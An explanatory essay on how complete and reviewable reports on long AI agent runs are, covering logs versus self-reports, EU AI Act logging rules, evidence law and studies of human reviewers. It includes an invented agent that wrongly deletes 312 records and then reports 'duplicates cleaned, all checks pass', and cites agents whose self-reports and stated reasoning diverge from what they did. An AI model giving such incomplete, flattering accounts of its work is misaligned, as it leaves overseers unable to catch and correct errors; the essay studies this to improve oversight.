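# Completeness and reviewability in reports on long AI agent runs

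## Long agent runs and what the person who delegated them gets back

AI agents carry out tasks by running programs, editing files, querying databases and sending messages. People now give them tasks that take hours. The software around an agent records every action, and when the agent stops, the person who set the task gets a report, usually a short message the agent wrote. The report's usefulness depends on its completeness and reviewability. Completeness is the share of what happened, and of what the agent knew, that the report contains. Reviewability is how well a given reader can find the errors that matter in the time available.

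A report that shows everything the agent did is too long for anyone to review, so it has to be shortened, and the shortened version may leave out an important error.

### Agents, steps and logs

Researchers have not agreed on what an agent is. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) define an agent in engineering terms as a model plus a harness, the ordinary software that assembles the model's input, calls the tools and tracks the current state.

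A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format (for instance, a database query). The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model uses it to write the next request. A step is one action by the agent, normally one tool call and its result. A run is everything the agent does on one delegated task, from the instruction to the final message.

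An agent can also start other agents, called subagents, and hand them parts of its work. Each subagent takes its own steps, often recorded in a separate log, and typically sends back only a summary. The agent that delegated the work can therefore end up in much the same position as the human who delegated to it.

The log, which many papers call a trace or a trajectory, is the harness's record of the run's steps, including each tool call, written as they happen. The self-report is the agent's own account of the run, usually its final message. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) bases a study of coding agents on the difference between the two. Self-reports can be checked against the log because the agent doesn't control how the log is worded. There is usually a lot to check, since the self-reports in the study's sessions referred to only about one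 action in eleven.

"Report" here means any account of a run that a person is meant to read, whether the agent, a different model, a fixed program or a colleague wrote it. The reviewer is the person who must decide whether to accept, correct or undo the work, and is often the person who delegated it.

### How long runs are at the end of 2026

Press coverage tends to confuse the time a task would take a person with the time the agent spends on it.

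METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known figures on how long tasks take people. It pays skilled professionals to do software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and times them. It then gives agents the same tasks and fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time a task takes people. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon measures task difficulty and does not directly measure how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

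By May 2026 the strongest models had outgrown METR's tasks, and METR marked every time horizon above 16 hours as unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on November 20, using a new suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news outlet The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

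"About a week" is a rough figure. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, because few people will spend weeks on a test task. Even the older measurements, which rest on timed human attempts, are quite uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the older analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. With an error of that size, a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Equal multiples of task length also don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so the tenfold increase from 3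 minutes to 30 is much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

METR's original tasks were also cleaner than most work, with success criteria that a program can check. Faisal reports a calculation that the investor Ramez Naam made from internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Naam estimated that on real tasks, the horizon at an 80% success rate was about 9 minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI. METR's chart would suggest figures 33 and 41 times as high. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described agents that carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, the company's data showed agents finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). People are therefore delegating days of work to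 systems that still need help with about half of these shorter tasks, so a thin report can do more harm than it would if agents nearly always succeeded.

Most figures on how long agents work come from the companies that sell them. Anthropic measured turns in Claude Code, its coding agent. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user, so it is close to a run. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell slightly. METR measures tasks by how long they would take a human, and its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from that period, was nearly five hours. Anthropic warns against comparing the two numbers directly, since METR's agents have no human to consult and their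 mistakes have no real consequences.

Those data are about ten months old and cover interactive sessions, in which a person is at or near the keyboard. Unattended runs can be far longer. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed one night in which Claude Code agents built 11 features of a phone app in 14.6 hours. A manager session, which wrote no code, started a new agent for each feature, approved its plan, had two other models review the change and merged the result. The night produced 34 transcripts and logs, plus the history of code changes. Blahunka had another agent analyse all of these records, and that agent estimated that it had put about 10% of the time in the wrong category. *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens*, by the developer rulestack, describes a more extreme case, in which a single prompt started a 23-hour run.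 Its 22 long-lived helper agents accounted for 2.34 billion of the tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. Token counts like this normally include text that a model rereads at every step, so the log would be much shorter than the total suggests, but still too long for a person to read in practice.

The number of steps an agent took is a better measure of how much it did than the number of hours it ran. On Blahunka's night, the model was working only 26% of the time. Most sessions contain few steps. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's corpus has 355,942 tool calls across 5,475 sessions with at least one call, an average of 65 per session. A session can include several instructions.

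The number of steps in a run is a poor guide to how much needs checking. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run took 22 minutes and 98 actions. Only two of those actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent, and a reviewer would have needed to know little else. Failures also lengthen a log, because repeated attempts can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty.

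Meanwhile, the same people are receiving more reports. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied the use of OpenAI's agent Codex in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who delegated at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold, and more than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. Users of Claude Code were by then spending an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions.

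New users of Claude Code let it act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which Anthropic interprets as a sign of active monitoring. That interpretation seems fair for daytime work, but users can't interrupt an overnight run while they're asleep, and the report may be the first thing the reviewer sees of the work.

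### An invented overnight run

In an invented example, a company tells an agent one evening to clean up its customer database. The agent works through the night, takes 1,200 steps and leaves a log of 900,000 words. At step 641, it deletes 312 records that it mistakes for duplicates. In the morning, the final message reads "duplicates cleaned, all checks pass", and the reviewer has 20 minutes to check the work.

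Assume that the reviewer reads 240 words a minute, which is generous for database output.

- The whole log takes 900,000 ÷ 240 = 3,750 minutes, or 62.5 hours. That is nearly eight working days, to check one night's work.
- In 20 minutes the reviewer reads 20 × 240 = 4,800 words, about 0.5% of the log.

At an average of 750 words a step, 4,800 words is a little over six steps. A reviewer who reads from the beginning reaches step 641 after more than 33 hours, and opening six steps at random gives a 1 in 200 chance of including it. Reading speed makes little difference, since someone who skims five times as fast still needs 12.5 hours for the log and covers under 3% of it in the time available.

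The reviewer asked the agent to remove duplicates, so the log may well contain many deletions, most of them correct. Searching the log for the word "delete" would be better than reading it all, but step 641 would look like the other deletions unless the reviewer compared the actual records.

The example is long but plausible. It has about 18 times as many steps as the average session in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's corpus. But its 900,000 words are roughly 1.2 million tokens, and Wang and colleagues mention a benchmark that simulates a vending business, with runs of more than 20 million tokens. When they assembled failed runs for their own study, they dropped seven logs of more than 200,000 characters. Their reason was that neither a person nor a model reads that much in one pass. The invented log would be about 27 times that limit.

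It is hard to call the final message a lie, since the agent did remove what it had classed as duplicates. Checks on the format of the remaining records will still pass after the agent deletes the wrong ones. A reviewer who has only those five words has no reason to open the log at step 641 in particular. One more line giving the number of records deleted and the rule for matching them would have taken a few seconds to read and might have raised a doubt. But a person or program has to choose which of the 1,200 steps to report in that line.

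### What the report is for

Whether a line is worth adding to a report depends on what the reviewer has to do next. Accepting the work, correcting it, undoing it, and answering for it later each require different information.

To accept the database, the reviewer needs to know what changed and what the checks tested. A report that all checks passed is useful only if the reviewer knows whether any of them would have detected a missing customer.

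Correcting the work requires knowing where the mistake occurred and having some idea of what the agent built on it. Any of the 559 steps after step 641 may have used the shortened customer list, for instance to compute a total or merge two tables.

Undoing it requires knowing which 312 records were affected and having a copy to restore them from, preferably before the company sends out its next invoices. Restoring the agent's own state will not bring the records back because, as Wang and colleagues point out, it does not reverse changes the agent has already made in outside systems. Such a restore would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs they analysed.

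The reviewer may have to answer for the work months later, when a customer asks where an account went or an auditor asks who approved the deletion. By then the reviewer has forgotten that morning, and the five-word message records only that the agent reported success. The full 900,000-word log helps at that point if it has been kept safe and searchable, even if nobody ever reads more than the page around step 641.

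## What a complete record contains, and who must keep one

A log with an entry for every tool call can still leave an investigator unable to say what the agent saw, why it acted or what it never checked. Someone who asks for a complete record may want any of four things:

- an entry for every event
- the inputs and outputs of each step, uncut
- the agent's reasons for each choice
- a way to establish what the agent did not do.

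A log can easily have one of these and lack the others, as the invented overnight run shows. In that run, an agent wrongly deletes 312 customer records at step 641.

### Every event

The harness records each tool call, but one call can do many things. Suppose that at step 641 the agent ran a script it had written earlier, and the script deleted 312 rows from the customer table. The harness log would have one entry for the script and none for the individual deletions. Only the database's transaction log would list those, and many databases discard it fairly soon.

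"Every event" always means every event at some boundary, which could be the tool call, the program that the call started, or the outside system that changed. Logging tool calls is a sensible default for following what the agent was doing. A company that wants to be able to reverse the agent's work should also log changes at the database.

The log also has to be stored where the agent can't change it. Coding agents often save their transcripts as ordinary files on the user's computer, and an agent with permission to delete files there could delete its own transcript, perhaps while cleaning up files. Redpanda's *AI agent audit trails* argues that a record fit for a regulator has to come from infrastructure beyond the agent's reach. Redpanda sells such infrastructure, but the argument doesn't depend on its product. Redpanda's list of what to record also includes whom the agent was acting for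 and who approved any large transfer or mass deletion, which a log of tool calls can miss. In the overnight run, an investigator would learn from these entries who gave the agent permission to delete customers.

### Inputs and outputs kept whole

At step 641, a log might contain only "delete: success", which would tell an investigator little beyond when the deletion happened. A log that records full contents would include the exact command, with its rule for matching records, and the database's response, which would normally give the number of rows deleted, 312. The deleted rows would appear in the log only if the agent had read them before deleting them.

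Harnesses often shorten long outputs before passing them to the model, so the record needs both the full output and a note of where the harness cut it. Suppose the agent asks a database for all possible duplicates, and the harness passes on only the first 200 of the 5,000 pairs returned. If the log keeps only those 200, it shows what the agent saw, but nobody can tell from it what the agent missed. If the log keeps all 5,000 without noting the cut, it is more misleading, because an investigator will assume the agent had the whole list when it decided.

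When a run exceeds the amount of text a model can take in, the harness may replace the older part of the model's input with a summary. By step 641, the agent could have been working from one paragraph about steps 1 to 400, and a record without that paragraph can't show what information the agent had.

Even a complete log of the main agent's inputs and outputs can omit what its subagents did. If the main agent had handed the search for duplicates to a subagent, the main log would contain the request and the 312 record numbers that came back, but the faulty matching rule would be in a different file. An investigator of Blahunka's night of app-building would need all 34 transcripts and logs, along with an identifier that connects each subagent's log to the call that started it.

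### Reasons

An agent's reasons are the part of a run that logs record least well. Many models write out some reasoning before they act, but model companies often pass on only a summary of it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found reasoning entries in only 11.5% of the coding sessions they studied, and the median entry was 40 characters long (the length of "These look like duplicates; deleting now"). Some collections of agent runs contain even less. The same researchers found that GUI-Odyssey, a public dataset of non-coding agent runs, stores the type and screen position of each action but nothing that the agent wrote.

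The full reasoning text would be better than a summary, but it would still show only what the model wrote, which may differ from what led it to act. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite earlier work in which models' stated reasoning differed from the process that produced their answers.

The missing reason for step 641 may matter less than one would expect. If the command matched customers on surname and postcode, an investigator can see the mistake in the command itself, since it would count a father and daughter at one address as one customer. A stated reason would help more where no command explains the agent's choice, such as restoring the older of two backups. A company that can keep only reasons or complete inputs and outputs should probably keep the inputs and outputs.

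### What the agent did not do

A log has no entry for a file the agent never opened, so an investigator has to infer from the lack of an entry that the agent didn't open it. This inference is only as reliable as the log is complete.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used this inference to check statements such as "I did not modify the config", which made up about 5% of the claims in the self-reports they studied. They counted such a claim as supported if no log entry touched the named file. The reverse check catches an agent that claims to have read a file it never opened. This method works well when tool calls name the things they act on. A script that changes every file in a folder need not name any of them, so a check by name would miss those changes.

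Searches that find nothing are easier to record, provided the harness doesn't drop empty results to save space. Suppose the agent searched for a backup of the customer table at step 630 and found none. That entry would be among the most important in the log, because it shows that the agent went ahead with the deletion after failing to find a backup.

Checks that the agent never attempted are the hardest to recover. The agent did not compare email addresses, ask a colleague or copy the table first. It also did not do countless irrelevant things, and the log records none of these omissions. To pick out the one that matters, even an investigator with a perfect log needs some statement of what should have happened, such as the original instruction, a company checklist or the agent's own plan. The plan is often missing, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could recover both a plan and a log in 2,646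 of 5,851 sessions. The record should therefore include whatever document set the expectations for the run.

### Why keep the record if the report is short

Hardly any of this belongs in a report, because 5,000 candidate pairs on the first page would make the morning reviewer's job harder. The record is for an investigator who may need it a year later, or may never need it.

The main argument for keeping it is that a report answers the questions its writer thought of. Later investigators ask other questions:

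- A customer complains that the agent read notes about her health. Which records did it open?
- The maker of a matching tool announces that for three weeks the tool mishandled accented names. Which runs used it?
- A security team finds a web page with hidden instructions aimed at agents. Did this agent visit the page before step 641?

Nobody would have put the answers in the morning message, and a message that covered every such question would be as long as the log. Anyone with the full record can write a new report to answer a new question, but nobody can rebuild the record from an old report. It therefore makes sense to be much more cautious about discarding a log than about shortening a report.

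Taken on its own, this argument would justify keeping everything about everyone forever, because there is no limit to the questions someone might one day ask. Lawmakers have mostly adopted narrower rules.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The logging duties in the EU's AI Act apply to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems used in employment decisions, education, law enforcement, credit and critical infrastructure, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as toys and medical devices. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it.

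Article 12 is a duty about design. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must "technically allow for" the automatic recording of events over its lifetime. The events to record are those relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially
- helping the provider to monitor the system after it goes on the market
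- helping the deployer to monitor its operation.

Article 12 requires less than the four senses of completeness do. It covers only relevant events and does not mention reasons. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record.

The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching the faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The log must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. It need not include images that matched nobody, so an investigator can't use it to find missed matches. That is probably the right choice, because keeping those images would create an archive of passers-by.

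Article 19, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19* page, separately requires providers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6), in the text at activeMind.legal, puts the same duty on deployers. Both articles allow other laws, in particular data protection law, to set a different period.

Both are also limited to logs under the company's own control. This could matter a great deal for agents, because the model company may hold the reasoning text, a hosting company may hold the harness's log, and the customer may hold the database's log. Each would keep its own part, and nobody would have to combine them. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, adds that a system's lifetime routinely outlasts the customer's contract with the supplier that stores its logs.

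None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems and a year later for AI in regulated products. In July 2026 the EU passed amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (official text on EUR-Lex) but left the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), the main reason for the delay was that the technical standards that companies needed to show compliance were not ready.

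### The logging standard

One of those standards is ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging. Voting on an earlier draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), ran from November 2025 to February 2026. Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* on 5 June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage and that its European companion, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for comment, so neither was final at that point.

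ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the technical content. The European standard links that content to the Act, and a company that follows it will be presumed to comply with the corresponding legal requirements. The May 2026 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), lists ISO/IEC 24970 among the documents it depends on. Its requirements begin with the concept of an event, and the problem with scripts and tool calls would have to show up there. The draft also has a clause on continually reassessing which events to log. This is sensible, but a company that adds events to its list still has no record of the ones it left out before the change.

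The engineering association VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarises an earlier draft of ISO/IEC 24970 clause by clause. Logging starts in three situations: routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. Entries should include timestamps and component identifiers, and user identities where privacy permits. The draft covers errors in much more detail, including codes, severity, retries, fallbacks and recovery steps. It does not impose a fixed format.

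This emphasis on errors suits conventional software, which tends to detect its own failures. But the deletion at step 641 succeeded as a database operation, so it produced no error code. A log that followed the draft would presumably record the deletion as routine activity, in less detail than a network timeout that the harness fixed automatically two steps later.

### Systems the Act does not reach

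These rules almost certainly don't cover the overnight agent. Cleaning up a customer database is not on the high-risk list, and neither is ordinary programming, which accounts for most of the long runs studied so far. The company could delete the whole log the next morning without breaching Article 19. If the same agent had ranked job applicants instead, the logging duties would apply once they come into force.

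That difference can arise without any change to the software. A company that gives a general-purpose agent a high-risk purpose can become the provider of a high-risk system, with the provider's duties. Normally the original supplier must then help by handing over documentation and giving technical access. Under the amended Article 25, as published on EUR-Lex, the supplier is exempt from this if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Suppliers of general agents have an obvious reason to put that restriction in their terms, and a customer who ignores it could have to give a regulator logs that only the supplier can produce.

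Several other groups fall outside the duties, or partly outside:

- Systems already on the market when the duties start stay exempt unless their design changes significantly. Cooley reads this as covering a whole type and model, so that new units of an old design may stay exempt too. Older systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
- The amendments take AI in machinery out of the Act's direct reach. Equivalent requirements, including those on logs, are due to arrive through machinery law by August 2028.
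- For AI in other regulated products, the Commission may limit Articles 12 and 19, among others, where the product's own law protects people equally well. It has until August 2027 to say where.
- People who use an AI system for private, non-professional purposes do not count as deployers.

The amendments also let the EU's AI Office order a company to retain all data and documents the Office considers necessary for assessing compliance. This applies to the systems the Office supervises itself, which include many that companies build on their own general-purpose models. Such an order could preserve far more than Article 12 requires, but it can't recover what the company has already deleted.

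### Five years for trading algorithms

Finance has stricter rules. Under the EU's MiFID II directive, which has applied since 2018, a firm that does high-frequency algorithmic trading must keep accurate records of all its orders, in time sequence, for five years and supply them to the regulator on request. The firm must also record each material change to its trading software, with the date, the nature of the change, and the names of the people who made and approved it.

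The records have to include cancelled orders, which can reveal spoofing, a form of market manipulation that uses orders the trader never means to complete. The trader places large offers to sell, which push the price down, then buys at the lower price and cancels the offers. A list of completed trades would show only what looked like a lucky purchase. The rule therefore preserves events that most summaries of a day's trading would reasonably leave out.

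The rule does not require a reason for each order. It can do without one because an investigator can use the record of software changes to identify which program was running, then replay the afternoon's market data through it. A conventional trading program will usually do the same thing again. Replay works much less well with language models, which can respond differently to identical input and whose makers withdraw old versions. For an agent, the log may be the only way to see what happened, which is an argument for keeping more of the contents than a trading firm would need.

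### Rule 1006

American courts have long faced the problem of evidence too bulky for anyone to read in a courtroom. They handle it with Rule 1006 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which deals with nearly the same trade-off as a report on a long run.

Suppose that one of the 312 customers sues the company, and the case turns on how many records the agent deleted and by what rule. No jury will read 900,000 words of database output. The company's expert goes through the log, counts the deletions and draws up a one-page table. The court may admit the table as proof of what the log contains, on these conditions:

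1. The log is so voluminous that the court can't conveniently examine it.
2. The log would itself be admissible as evidence.
3. The company makes the original log, or a duplicate, available to the customer's side at a reasonable time and place, so that they can examine or copy it.
4. The company produces the log in court if the judge orders it to.

The rule took its current form on 1 December 2024. Before that, courts disagreed about how to treat such a summary. Some told juries that it was only a guide to the evidence, not evidence itself. Some required the underlying documents to be in evidence first, and others refused the summary if the documents were already in evidence. Under the amended rule, the summary is evidence whether or not anyone has introduced the originals. Charts that merely help a jury follow other evidence now come under a separate new rule, Rule 107, and normally don't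 count as evidence.

The added weight comes with a risk, because a judge can exclude the summary if the danger of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value. The committee that drafted the amendment noted that a summary may fail this test if it is argumentative or does not accurately reflect the underlying material. "Duplicates cleaned, all checks pass" would be hard to defend as a summary of the overnight log.

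Under the rule, the opposing party can examine the originals and has every reason to look for mistakes in the summary, so the person who decides does not have to read everything or take the summary on trust. A company that had thrown away the log could not use the rule, because it would have no originals to make available. Federal courts can also penalise a party that fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records once it expects a lawsuit, whether or not the AI system is high-risk.

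Much of this applies to agents. Readers can rely on a short report as long as the full log exists and people other than the report's author can inspect it. It is harder to find an opponent who will check that log. The customer's lawyers have months and a client who gains from every error they find, while the morning reviewer has 20 minutes and wants the job to be finished. An available log that nobody has the time or motive to open gives much less protection than it would in court. Courts also usually want to hear from a person who prepared or supervised the summary, whom the other side can question under oath, and there is no real equivalent when an agent summarises its own run.

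### The case against keeping everything

The most serious objection comes from data protection. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organisations to hold only the personal data they need for a stated purpose (data minimisation) and to keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires (storage limitation). A log of the overnight run could contain names, addresses and payment histories for thousands of customers, most of them unconnected to any duplicate.

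This conflicts with the argument from unforeseen questions. "Somebody might want to know one day" is not a purpose in the GDPR's sense, and the British regulator, which applies very similar rules, tells organisations not to collect personal data just in case it proves useful. The conflict is only partial, because investigating errors and answering complaints are valid purposes. But the company has to name those purposes, choose a retention period that fits them, and delete the log when that period ends. For high-risk systems, the AI Act's six-month retention period will provide part of the justification, but the company in the example has to supply its own.

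It would be worse if another customer had asked the company to erase her data and the agent had correctly done so at step 700. A log that keeps inputs and outputs whole may still hold a copy of the erased data. The reviewer needs such copies for the 312 mistaken deletions, but here a copy defeats the purpose of the deletion. The harness can't distinguish the two kinds of deletion when it writes the entry.

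Passwords and access keys also end up in logs, because agents read configuration files and print the results of commands. Anyone who steals the log may gain access to whatever the agent could reach. Filters that blank out secrets work on familiar formats but miss others, and they sometimes remove text that an investigator would need. According to VDE's summary, the draft of ISO/IEC 24970 addresses this through rules on who may read, write or delete logs. It also does not require companies to keep all logs indefinitely, and reserves long-term storage for those that law or regulation requires.

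Cost is the weakest objection to keeping a complete record, at least for text. At about six bytes a word, the overnight log takes up 5.4 megabytes, roughly the size of two phone photos. If the model reread the entire run at every step and the harness saved everything it read each time, the total would be about 540 million words, or 3.2 gigabytes. Saving only what is new at each step avoids nearly all of that. Screenshots and database copies take far more space than text, but the main expense is likely to be people's time. Somebody has to secure the logs, and if the other side in a lawsuit asks for them, the company's lawyers will have to go through them first.

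A reasonable compromise is to keep different parts of the record for different lengths of time. The list of events, with times, commands and counts but without customers' details, is small and fairly harmless, so a company could keep it for years. It could delete the full contents after a few months, and the copies of deleted rows even sooner, once the reviewer has had a fair chance to notice a mistake. A customer who complained in the second year could still learn that the agent deleted 312 records that night and what rule it used to choose them, but the company could no longer tell her whether hers was one of them.

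## How much of a run a person can review

The five-word message about the customer database is some use to a reviewer who only wants to know whether the agent finished or crashed, but useless to one who wants to know whether the deleted records were really duplicates. A report is therefore reviewable to the extent that a particular reader, in a particular amount of time, would reach the right answer to a particular question.

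Changing any of the four can change the result. A salesperson who has known the customers for ten years might look down a list of the 312 deleted names and spot a father and daughter within a minute. A database administrator probably wouldn't, but could compare every name with last week's backup if given a whole day instead of 20 minutes. In principle, a company could measure reviewability by giving many such readers reports on runs with and without errors and counting how often they judge correctly. It would also have to count false alarms, because a reader who rejected every run would catch all the errors without being able to tell good runs from bad ones.

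Readability and explainability are both different from reviewability. "Duplicates cleaned, all checks pass" is easy to read, but it doesn't give a person enough detail to review the work. Explainability means that the agent gives reasons for what it did. A reason such as "same surname and postcode" would help here, but a fluent reason can also make a wrong step sound sensible.

Some results are easier to check than others, however the report is written. A program can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, so the reviewer doesn't need to know how the agent found it. A cleaned customer table is much harder to check because any customers the agent wrongly deleted are no longer in it, so the reviewer depends more on the report.

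### The argument from limited attention

People who distrust short reports often ask to see everything instead. The argument against this has three premises:

1. The reviewer has little time.
2. Reading the log would take far more time than that.
3. Detail that nobody reads protects nobody.

If all three hold, showing a reviewer the whole log is not oversight. All three are roughly true of the overnight run, but each needs qualification.

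The shortage of time is partly a choice. The company could give the reviewer longer, and should if a mistake would do serious harm, but spending 62 hours checking one night's work removes most of the reason for delegating it. The company could also split the log among several people, but reading it in 20 minutes would take 188 of them. If step 641 was the only serious error, 187 would find nothing. The person who read that step could well see only an ordinary deletion, because the matching rule that made it wrong might be in someone else's share. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, the error typically entered about a fifth of the way through, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was two-thirds of the run. Those figures are rough, since a language model did the annotation and most of the runs were short. Still, it would be better to divide the review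 by question than by page, with one person checking every deletion and another every email.

The second premise is true of reading a log but not of searching it, which takes seconds. In 72% of the failed runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. But the annotating model was working on runs already known to have failed, while the morning reviewer doesn't know that anything is wrong and has to think of what to search for. Search helps a reviewer answer specific questions, such as whether the agent emailed any customers, but it is much less help in finding out whether anything went wrong.

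Taken literally, the third premise is false, because an unread log can still help the company answer a customer's complaint a year later. It is true if it means only that detail nobody reads in time can't stop the harm. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) distinguishes oversight, which can stop an action, from governance, which makes an organisation answer for it. A log that nobody opens until the complaint arrives serves only governance. It may also deter carelessness in the people who set an agent's permissions, since a court might one day read it, but it is much less clear whether it deters the agent itself.

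So giving someone the log, even a searchable one, doesn't mean the run has been reviewed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) starts from a similar premise, that people can't approve every action as agents' chains of actions grow longer. It recommends that people make decisions at defined points, chosen by the action's risk and reversibility, along with batch review and help from AI.

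### How developers review agents' work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All but one used agents several times a week. Much of their oversight took place before the agent started: they restricted what it could do, worked out a plan with it and split the task into small pieces. They rarely watched it work. Afterwards, when they reviewed the output, many of them relied on shortcuts:

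- treating the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done
- taking passed tests as proof that the code was correct
- glancing over the changes and the agent's summaries for anything odd
- trusting the agent on subjects they didn't know.

One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit" to them. Another developer read and approved every line of serious work because colleagues would make decisions that relied on that developer knowing exactly how the code behaved.

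Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair for the relatively small tasks their participants delegated. On the overnight run, however, all of the shortcuts could fail together, because the plan was to remove duplicates, the checks passed, the deletions looked ordinary, and the reviewer may not have known the customers. Twelve of the 17 participants worked for the same technology company as the researchers, so the study can't show how common the shortcuts are elsewhere.

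In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers use the coding agent Cline to write a script that found a particular Excel file and copied data from it. The engineers paid most attention while planning. Once Cline began producing a lot of text, two of them looked around the room, and a third made the remark that became the paper's title. The engineers then answered questions without being able to look back. None could say how many functions the script contained, and only two could reliably summarise the first one.

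The study covered one easy task and four people, and the number of functions matters little to someone who already has the right spreadsheet. Checking only the output is reasonable when the output is easy to check. The study is better evidence of what people skip than of any harm from skipping it.

### Thirty-six people who could have read everything

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) did measure the harm, in a larger experiment. The researchers gave 36 people six short Python tasks each to complete with a coding agent. They arranged for the agent's first attempt to be correct in two tasks, to contain an error that made the automated checks fail in two others, and to contain a silent error, which passed the checks, in the last two. In the instructions, they warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

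Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors with a usable result (39%). For 34 of the 43 errors they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had caught the error.

Participants did some checking beyond the compulsory automated test in 65 of the 71 cases. In 23 cases the checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40, participants tested something specific to the task, and 35 of those tests produced evidence that exposed the error. In five cases, they had that evidence but didn't understand what it meant.

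In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds. Testing a cancelled charge was sensible but could not reveal this error. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed it, because the balance should have been zero.

These results suggest that shortening a report may not be enough. Each participant had only a single function to review, rather than 900,000 words, and moved on only when satisfied with it, so lack of time can't explain most of the misses. A short report must also direct the reader to the right test, which for the overnight run might mean comparing a few deleted records with the ones the agent kept.

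The 39% figure is specific to the errors the researchers planted, and success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Python beginners fixed 17% of the silent errors, while advanced Python programmers fixed 57%. Experience with agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, although some of the extra time presumably went on repairs.

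After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done, and their success rate then rose from 28% to 51%. This was mainly because they chose better checks and understood the results more fully, though practice may also have helped. Their confidence barely changed. Better displays may not make people's confidence match their performance either. In user studies that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite, an interface for finding errors in agents' logs raised people's confidence more than their accuracy.

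A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

### Rare errors and long watches

A third of the tasks in that experiment contained a silent error. A good agent would make such errors much less often, and older research suggests that people miss more errors when they are rare.

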